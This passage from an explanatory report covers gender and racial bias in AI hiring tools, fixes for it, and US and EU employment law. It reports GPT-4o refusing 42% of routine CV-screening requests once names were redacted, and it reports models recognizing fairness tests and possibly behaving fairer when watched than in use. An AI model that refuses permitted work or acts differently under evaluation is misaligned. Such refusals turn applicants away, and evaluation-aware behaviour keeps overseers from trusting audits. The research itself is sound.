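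score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The second term is an exploration bonus. An applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 5 points scores 29.8, ahead of someone with a 22% chance and an uncertainty of 2 points, who scores 25.9. The uncertainty is larger for people whose features are unusual in the training data:

uncertainty = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

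Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list and V measures how much the features have varied among past interviewees. If gender were the only feature and 200 of 1,000 past interviewees were women, the bonus would be 12.4 points for a woman and 3.1 for a man. With ten times as much data, it would fall to 3.9 and 1.0. The advantage therefore shrinks as the model learns, and it disappears if the group turns out to be weaker. Unlike balancing, which gives more weight to the women already in the data, exploration gathers data on new ones.

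Li and colleagues trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. They compared the exploring model with a conventional one and with the firm's recruiters, each choosing the same number of people.

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees later hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Women among those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
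| Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among real interviewees. They compared the half ranked highest by the conventional model with the half ranked highest by a model of the recruiters' choices. Among interviewees who were in only one of these halves, the firm hired 17% of the conventional model's picks and 7% of the recruiter model's.

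The conventional model chose more women than the model with the exploration bonus did. Women made up about a third of the firm's applicants and interviewees, so there was plenty of data on them. The bonus made a large difference for Black and Hispanic applicants, who were much rarer. Women might benefit in the same way at an employer with few women in its interview records, but nobody has shown this yet.

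Li and colleagues also blinded the exploring model by removing gender, race and ethnicity from both the prediction and the bonus. It still chose more women than the recruiters did, and its hiring rate fell only slightly. Black and Hispanic applicants fell from 24% to 14% of those selected, compared with 10% for the recruiters. The largest change was among Asian applicants, who rose from 43% to 63%, while white applicants fell from 33% to 23%. Before blinding, Asian applicants had received small bonuses because being Asian was common in the data. Afterwards, the model gave more weight to their less common education and work histories. An employer therefore can't assume that blinding a model will leave the rest of its scoring unchanged.

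A quota did worse. When Li and colleagues made the conventional model match the racial and ethnic mix of the applicant pool, only about 10% of its picks would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' picks. They think this is because applicants arrive continuously, and a fixed share for every 100 applicants forces the firm to choose too many people from a group in some weeks and too few in others.

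The study replayed old records, so the models could learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed. Being hired also doesn't mean that someone does the job well. Among the 180 people with performance ratings, higher model scores were associated with better ratings, though often not significantly, while applicants whom the recruiters would have preferred were less likely to get a top rating. Li and colleagues warn that this group may not be typical. They also note that hiring decisions and performance ratings both depend on managers' judgement, so the study can show that a model serves the firm's criteria better, but not that those criteria are fair to women.

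## Screening with general-purpose language models

An employer can now screen applications without training a model. It gives a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, a job advert, a CV and a written instruction called a prompt, and asks for a score or a yes or no. Neither remedy applies directly. The employer can't balance the training data, because the developer has already trained the model on a huge collection of text. The employer can't choose the features either, because the model reads the whole CV. Developers of most leading commercial models also keep the weights private, so the employer can't edit the internal representation.

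That leaves changing the prompt or the CV. Removing identifying details from a CV leaves clues for these models too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that the models could still infer applicants' backgrounds from details such as languages and hobbies, and that the results differed between groups.

### Which gender the models favour

Amazon's tool learned to prefer men. Most recent language models lean slightly the other way when they decide whom to interview.

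Gao, Jiang and Yan ran the largest 2026 test, in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Thirteen models each played an HR manager and judged 48,048 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so its selection-rate gap was (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in men's favour. In the table, negative gaps favour women, and the last column is calculated from the counts in the paper.

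| Model | Applicants accepted | Gap in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | −0.03 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | −0.53 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −0.67 | 5.7% |
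| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | −0.68 | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −5.80 | 10.5% |

Ten models favoured women, two had no significant gap and only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men. Gemma's gap is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The shift over time from favouring men to favouring women is also less clear than the table makes it look, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023.

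Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points is large for a model that accepts only a quarter of applicants. It accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, which puts the men's rate just below the threshold of four-fifths of the women's rate. GPT-5.4-mini had a gap near zero, but it gave the man and the woman different answers in about one pair in 14. These differences almost cancelled out, and some were probably caused by particular names rather than gender.

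*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no significant gender gap in newer models. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This is encouraging, but the hiring part used only 12 basic CVs and short prompts with no company details, and such details turn out to matter. Developers have since released newer models.

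The gender bias can reverse when models estimate pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test, estimated $899 more for men in the ordinary recruiter role.

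Part of that pay gap came from the wording. The male versions had adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones had adjectives such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the effect of this wording separately from that of the name, title and pronouns on 300 CVs, using four models in both roles. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while the man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, report a similar split between hiring and pay in models from 2024 and earlier. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most of them offered her less money.

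Evidence that models favour men in male-dominated jobs is thin. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. Hoffstedde and colleagues' own test, in Japanese, found that models favoured women about as much for finance manager and doctor as for nurse and secretary. The wording of adverts could still matter, since *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that it strongly changed how open models treated applicants of different races.

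When an employer asks a model to compare applicants side by side, their order can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic one they measured. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four other models instead picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

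### Why newer models might favour women

Gao and colleagues suspect that the gaps come from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Developers use this stage partly to reduce prejudice, and they may have overcorrected. Hoffstedde and colleagues favour the same explanation, and note that the Western commercial models in their study had larger gaps than DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. That pattern isn't reliable, since a later DeepSeek model had the second-largest gap in Gao and colleagues' table. Neither study compared a model before and after post-training.

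Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared a model's gender bias at different stages of training, although in stories rather than hiring. They used OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked each copy to write about a worker in one of 15 occupations without giving the worker's gender, and recorded which gender the model chose. The odds that it chose a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before post-training, 2.77 times as high after the second and 3.14 times as high after the third.

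The evidence only partly supports the post-training explanation. Even before post-training, OLMo 3 assumed a larger share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations checked. The data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of its mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men, so word counts don't explain the shift. Jobs such as mechanic and carpenter stayed overwhelmingly male in the stories. The link to hiring is also uncertain, because a model that assumes a nurse is a woman might not score a female nurse any higher.

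Gerszberg and colleagues suggest another possibility, that models overcompensate when a prompt looks likely to expose bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models can recognize obvious tests. They gave models four identical applications under different names, then asked in a fresh session what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equally every time. If this is common, a simple test could make a model look fairer than it is in use.

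### Telling the model to ignore gender

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Early studies found that this worked. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked with prompts more like those a real employer would write.

One study tested language models on 111 real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns changed to signal a white or Black man or woman. The models decided whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. The simple version of the prompt had little other detail, while the realistic version named the company and the job's location and included text about the company's culture from its careers page.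 Some prompts also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates.

Gaps of up to 12 points appeared once the researchers added realistic details, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The 12-point gap was between Black and white applicants, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The table gives the gender gaps with Meta's details, calculated from figures in the paper's appendix and averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers again mean a gap in favour of women.

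| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after editing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.8 | −6.1 | Not possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | Not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.7 | −2.6 | Not possible |
| Mistral Small 24B | +0.3 | −6.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.9 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.2 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

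For most models, the instructions kept the gender gap close to zero with the simple prompt but not with the realistic one. GPT-4o had a noticeable gap even with the simple prompt.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer nearly eliminated the racial gap with Meta's details, but the gap returned when the researchers told the model to be highly selective. When the prompt asked for both reasoning and selectivity, the gender gap averaged nearly 8 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gender gap was 14 points, when Gemini accepted 36% of the men and 50% of the women. This was with the longest instruction, which warned that a hiring system might, with good intentions, favour one group.

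Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gaps came from Meta's careers page, which mentioned wanting "people from all backgrounds". When they removed the diversity-related text, the gaps stayed about the same size. Text from Palantir's careers page, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in the same direction. The gaps grew as the prompts became more realistic, which is evidence against the idea that models favour women mainly when a test is obvious.

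The models also reacted to college names. The researchers removed names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university nearby, such as Emory. All four open models favoured the applicants from Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. This test covered only race, but a women's college could plausibly act as a gender clue in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that college names can also signal other things, such as prestige.

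A recruiter reading the models' explanations would not have noticed any of this. The researchers searched the explanations for mentions of race or gender, both themselves and with GPT-4o, and found none. They looked especially closely at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when only the demographic signals did. One CV described a network specialist with about 20 years' experience. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview, and the explanation was that the experience outweighed an unpolished CV and a government background. Under the name Todd Baker, the candidate was rejected because of those same two things.

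Other prompts have done no better. Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding a line about diversity, equity and inclusion, asking for reasons, and doing both, but none of these reduced bias consistently across models. Asking for reasons made the models hire fewer people overall. In Keita and colleagues' study, telling the model that it was a senior HR expert with fairness training widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

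### Editing the model while it reads

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to change the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. The method is related to LEACE and the other erasure methods, but it doesn't need labelled CVs or retraining. It has four steps, which they carried out for gender and race in every layer of the model.

1. Run the model on a set of artificial decision scenarios that signal the person's gender, and average the activations separately for men and for women. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
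2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u that points from women to men.
3. Work out how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation v to that midpoint along u:

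v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose an activation has two numbers, which vary equally, and the averages are (4, 6) for men and (1, 2) for women. The difference is (3, 4), so the unit vector u in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). Men's average lies at 7.2 along u and women's at 2.2, so the midpoint is 4.7. An applicant whose activation is (3, 5) lies at 5.8, which is 1.1 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.1 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.34, 4.12), which lies at 4.7. Every applicant ends up at 4.7 along u, and the rest of the activation doesn't change.

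Before using the midpoint, the researchers tried setting the value to zero. This worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value the model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

The edit kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also removed most of the college effect, although the researchers had found the directions using artificial scenarios with no colleges to compare. Mistral's gender gap fell the most, from 6.8 points to 2.4. Gemma 2 had almost no gender gap before the edit.

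The 2.5-point limit applies to averages over the four instructions, but an employer uses only one, and the gap with a single instruction could be larger. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B's gap in women's favour was 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 after it. Each figure is based on about 222 decisions per gender, so some of that is noise.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. These scores are weak evidence of whether the edited models still picked the best candidates, which the study did not measure. With Meta's details, the edit also raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising every group to the highest group's rate would explain only about half of that increase, so an employer would need to reset its cut-off.

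The larger obstacle is that an employer cannot edit a model it reaches only through a commercial service, though it can edit an open model that it runs itself. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so the results might differ for a specific vacancy.

### Hiding the name: a test in Japanese

Hoffstedde and colleagues compared two fixes that need no access to a model's weights: telling the model to ignore gender and automatically removing the candidate's name. They took 60 CVs, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in Japan's standard format. Each CV appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for a senior and a junior role in each field.

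Without any fix, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same CV. The gap was significant for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, which surprised the researchers because Japanese companies have been so male-dominated. A 0.16-point gap is small, but it could matter where many applicants have almost the same score.

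| What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Told the model to disregard the name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name | The gap went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not a significant change |
| Replaced the name with a placeholder, using OpenAI's Privacy Filter | The gap shrank by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero, in the four models that could be tested |

The instruction failed even though it described the exact problem. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better, but the result is consistent with what Karvonen and Marks found.

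Removing the name almost eliminated the measured bias, but the design made that result almost inevitable. The men's and women's versions differed only in the name, so the prompts were identical without it. The test does show that the filter works on Japanese names, since it missed none, and that hiding the name didn't shift scores in general. However, it can't establish whether removing the name would work as well on real CVs, where men and women also differ in their hobbies, wording and career breaks.

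GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which the filter had replaced the name with a placeholder, so the researchers left the model out of the comparison. An employer that treated a refusal as a rejection would turn away applicants for no reason, and might never notice. Sending those applications to a human recruiter would be safer.

Where hiding the name isn't enough, Matton and colleagues' averaging over gender-swapped CVs is another option, though a weaker one for models without fine-tuning.

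## What employment law allows

Hiding applicants' names from a screening model raises few legal questions, but using gender records to correct the model raises more, because employers can be liable both for an unjustified gender gap and for treating applicants differently because of their sex. In the United States, both rules come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers most employers with at least 15 employees. The European Union has similar rules, and its AI Act adds requirements for the training data.

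### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic, as when a recruiter marks women down. Disparate impact means using a practice, such as a height requirement for a desk job, that looks neutral but excludes more of one group without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court recognised impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma or a test pass that had little to do with the work. Congress wrote such claims into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo that argues for narrowing these claims, sets out the three steps of a case:

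1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is the job-relatedness defence.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Employers A and B each hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so the ratio is 20/40 = 0.5 and both fail. To pass without changing the men's rate, each would have to hire 32% of its 200 female applicants, or 64 women instead of 40.

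At the second step, Employer B could show that it hired 80% of the qualified applicants of each gender, which is good evidence for its defence if its measure of qualification is sound. Only 50 qualified women applied, so hiring 64 would have meant taking at least 14 unqualified ones. Employer A rejected 60 qualified women and would struggle to explain why. If its recruiters marked them down for being women, it could also lose a disparate treatment case.

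The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer can also validate a selection procedure by showing that its scores predict job performance, that it is a sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. A work-sample test suits the second method, which doesn't require the hundreds of staff a statistical study can need.

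These guidelines may not last. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts, effective January 2027. That would remove the official way of proving the defence, but the claim and the defence would remain because both are in the statute.

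### Limits on correcting a gap

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited what an employer can do about a gap in pass rates after seeing the test results. New Haven, Connecticut, had tested its firefighters for promotion. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%) and 3 of 8 Black candidates did (37.5%), a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

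The firefighters won. The Court held that an employer can't take race-based action to avoid a disparate-impact claim unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, since the exams appeared to be job-related. But the Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Rejecting a model's shortlist because it has too few women therefore looks riskier than testing and retraining the model on old applications before using it to hire anyone.

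In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from majority groups do not need extra evidence to claim discrimination, which matters to employers whose remedy for gender bias disadvantages men. Lower courts had required such evidence from a heterosexual woman who claimed that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. The case concerned disparate treatment, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same reasoning applies to disparate impact claims.

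Men can challenge a model that prefers women. In Gao and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Haiku preferred women and narrowly failed the four-fifths rule. The paired applicants had the same education and work history, so a man passed over in such a case might also have a disparate treatment claim.

Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of sex. Congress added this rule in 1991, mainly to stop "race norming", in which public employment offices reported job seekers' test scores relative to those of others in the same racial group. Lipton and colleagues' proposal to set separate cut-offs for men and women would almost certainly break this rule if the model's score counts as a test. A score calculated from a CV may not count as one, but separate cut-offs would probably be disparate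 treatment anyway.

Title VII also states that it does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce, but this clause does not itself forbid a preference. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a California county to count sex as one factor in promoting a woman to road dispatcher, a type of job in which it had employed no women. The county's plan was meant to correct a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, and it set aside no posts for women. The decision still stands, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have undermined it. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines in July 2026, so an employer relying on *Johnson* now has less official support.

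### Whether balancing counts as treatment by sex

Most of the remedies fall between deleting a name and setting separate cut-offs for men and women, because they use gender to build the model but not to score new applicants. No court appears to have ruled on whether this is lawful, so the risks in the table are judgements.

| Remedy | Does the score use the applicant's recorded gender? | Legal risk in the US |
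|---|---|---|
| Deleting names and irrelevant proxies | No | Low |
| Headcount balancing | No | Fairly low, but it often does little |
| Using gender in training and averaging it out | No | Uncertain, probably moderate |
| Per-outcome balancing or independence reweighting | No | Uncertain, higher without evidence of label bias |
| Penalising group differences during training | No | Uncertain, higher if the aim is equal selection rates |
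| Separate cut-offs, or a bonus that depends on gender | Yes | High |

The argument against reweighting is that the employer sorts people by sex and changes the outcome because of it. At employers A and B, independence reweighting gives each hired woman more weight than each hired man, and even a model that is blind to sex can pass on some of the effect through proxies. Under Title VII, an employer is liable if sex was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if the employer had other motives.

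The Office of Legal Counsel argues more broadly that, for race, even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because it harms the people who are "balanced down". Applied to sex, this argument could cover reweighting, a training penalty, or a vendor's practice of dropping features until a model passes the four-fifths rule. It could even cover deleting a proxy if the employer did so to reach a particular share of women.

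The case for reweighting is that the weights apply to old records, and the people in them aren't competing for the new job. Two new applicants with the same application get the same score. An unweighted model built on prejudiced decisions isn't a neutral baseline either, because it already reflects applicants' sex. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that taking race into account while building a model is not always disparate treatment, and the same argument could apply to sex. *Ricci* offers some support because it allows employers to consider fairness when they design a test.

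The employer's reason for using the weights could determine whether they are lawful. Employer A could use blind work-sample tests to show that its records understate women's ability, and defend the weights as a correction of bad data. Even after independence reweighting, its data would favour qualified men. Employer B has no such defence, because its data was already unbiased and reweighting would tilt it towards qualified women. A man rejected as a result could reasonably argue that the weights gave women a preference.

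Pope and Sydnor's method, which includes gender in training and then gives every new applicant the same gender value, seems easier to defend. It doesn't aim for a particular selection rate, and it can leave a difference between men's and women's rates if a job-relevant factor explains it. An opponent could still object that the employer used sex to set the weights on the other factors. In the career-gap example, a man without a gap loses the advantage that a gender-blind model would have given him. But that advantage came from reviewers who had taken a point off every woman's score, so he would be asking to keep the benefit of their bias.

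Leaving gender in the finished model would be much harder to justify, even if it made predictions more accurate. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a pension plan could not make women pay more on the grounds that women live longer on average. By the same reasoning, an employer shouldn't add points to women's scores just because women in its records performed better. Li and colleagues' exploration bonus has a similar problem when it depends on gender.

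Concept erasure, which edits a model's representation so that gender can't be read from it, doesn't require a new applicant's gender either. But when men and women have different qualification rates, as at employer B, it can have the same effect as adding points to women's scores. A challenger could argue that this amounts to a score adjustment. The version by He and colleagues, which equalises men and women within the qualified group and within the unqualified group, avoids that effect when the labels are fair.

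### The 2025 order and the 2026 memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", on April 23, 2025. Its purpose, as quoted in Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), a fact sheet, the White House claims that such liability leads to race-oriented policies that rebalance outcomes.

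The order told federal agencies to make enforcing these rules a low priority, according to Orrick's *Executive order targets disparate-impact liability, promotes meritocracy* (2025). The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. A president can change enforcement priorities but cannot repeal Title VII.

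The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further in its memo of June 9, 2026. The EEOC's chair had asked whether Title VII's impact rules were constitutional as the agency applied them. The office answered that they were not, because they pushed employers to make race-based decisions to avoid being sued. It proposed to keep impact claims only as a way of detecting practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination, with three changes:

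- An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and blind auditions would count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- An applicant would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- An applicant's proposed alternative would have to work equally well, taking cost and other burdens into account.

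Under these rules, an employer could easily defend a model that relies on years of experience, and perhaps one that penalises career gaps. An applicant would need to point to a model with a smaller gender gap that predicts performance equally well at similar cost. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, reweighting barely changed overall accuracy, which suggests that such models can exist. But an applicant who proposed reweighting would face the memo's other argument, that changing a practice to change the balance is itself discrimination, so removing an irrelevant proxy would be a safer proposal.

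The Office of Legal Counsel's memo has two weak points. First, *Griggs* allowed liability even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intent, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect. That explains why the case might have come out the same way on the memo's reading, but the Supreme Court's stated reasoning concerned the consequences of employment practices, not only the motives for them. Second, the memo is mostly about race. The Supreme Court applies its strictest constitutional test to racial classifications and a somewhat less demanding one to sex classifications, so the memo's argument is weaker when applied to remedies for a gender gap.

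Kim and another law professor, Olatunde Johnson, accuse the office of inventing a conflict with the Constitution and of offering no evidence that impact rules force employers to discriminate, according to the abstract of their reply in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The clause on preferential treatment supports their claim that Title VII never required proportional hiring. However, the office can point to *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as requiring a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could take a similar view of Title VII.

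The memo is not a court ruling, and lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* argues that it binds only the EEOC.

### What applicants and states can still enforce

Job applicants can still bring their own impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. National Law Review warns that some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government by requiring bias audits of hiring software and applying their own impact standards. It advises employers to keep their validation records, which they may need in court even if the federal guidelines disappear.

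Illinois and California have rules that affect the choice of remedy. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and it specifically bans using zip codes as a proxy. In California, regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit there, so an employer that avoided measuring its gender gap for fear of appearing to act on sex would be poorly placed to defend itself.

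*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is mainly about whether applicants can sue the company that makes the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's tools screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

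Those rulings did not decide whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone, and Workday denies that it does. The case doesn't concern sex, so it cannot settle whether a vendor may balance its training data by gender or must remove proxies. It does suggest that vendors, not only their customers, may have to defend the results. The 2026 memo expressly excludes the separate statute on age discrimination, so its reasoning does not directly apply to the age claim.

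### The European Union's rules on training data

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An employer can justify a practice that indirectly disadvantages women if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The Court of Justice also allows limited preferences for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically favoured women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that still required the employer to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. An automatic bonus for women in a screening model looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*, though neither case dealt with training data.

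The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data for such systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties fall mainly on the company that develops the system, which is often a vendor. An employer that builds its own system takes on these duties.

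Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be representative of the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. If 20% of the applicants for a job are women, a dataset with 20% women could meet that requirement, as long as it includes enough women for the model to learn from. Balancing the numbers of men and women is one way to give a small group more influence on the model, but the Act doesn't require it.

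A representative dataset does not satisfy the rest of the article either. Employer A's records accurately show who applied, but they list 60 qualified women as failures. The developer would have to look for that bias and address it. One could also argue that the wrong labels are errors in the data, which would favour collecting better labels over reweighting the bad ones. At employer B, equal numbers of men and women would correct nothing, because the labels are already fair.

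The hiring rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2, 2027. In the meantime, employers in the EU still have to comply with existing discrimination and data protection laws.

Developers may generally use gender data to test for bias. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, but not to a record that someone is a man or a woman. An employer still needs a lawful basis for using that record, such as a legitimate interest in preventing discrimination, and must tell applicants how it will use their data and collect no more than it needs. Information revealing that someone is transgender may need the extra protection.

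Article 10 also lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A vendor that wanted to check whether a fix for gender bias had harmed women from an ethnic minority would have to meet these conditions for the ethnicity data, but not for the gender data.

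## Checking shortlists and hires

An employer that has balanced its data, removed proxies or edited its model still has to check how the model treats applicants. It can do this in four ways, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

| Check | What the employer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired-CV test | Old applications and a list of gender signals | Proxies that the test doesn't swap |
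| Both gaps, job by job | Gender records and a fair measure of who is qualified | Small gaps, when few people apply |
| Ranking of stronger and weaker candidates | Pairs of CVs in which one is clearly better | Choices between people with different strengths |
| Interviews, offers and hires | Records from every later stage | The reason women's share changes |

### Paired-CV tests

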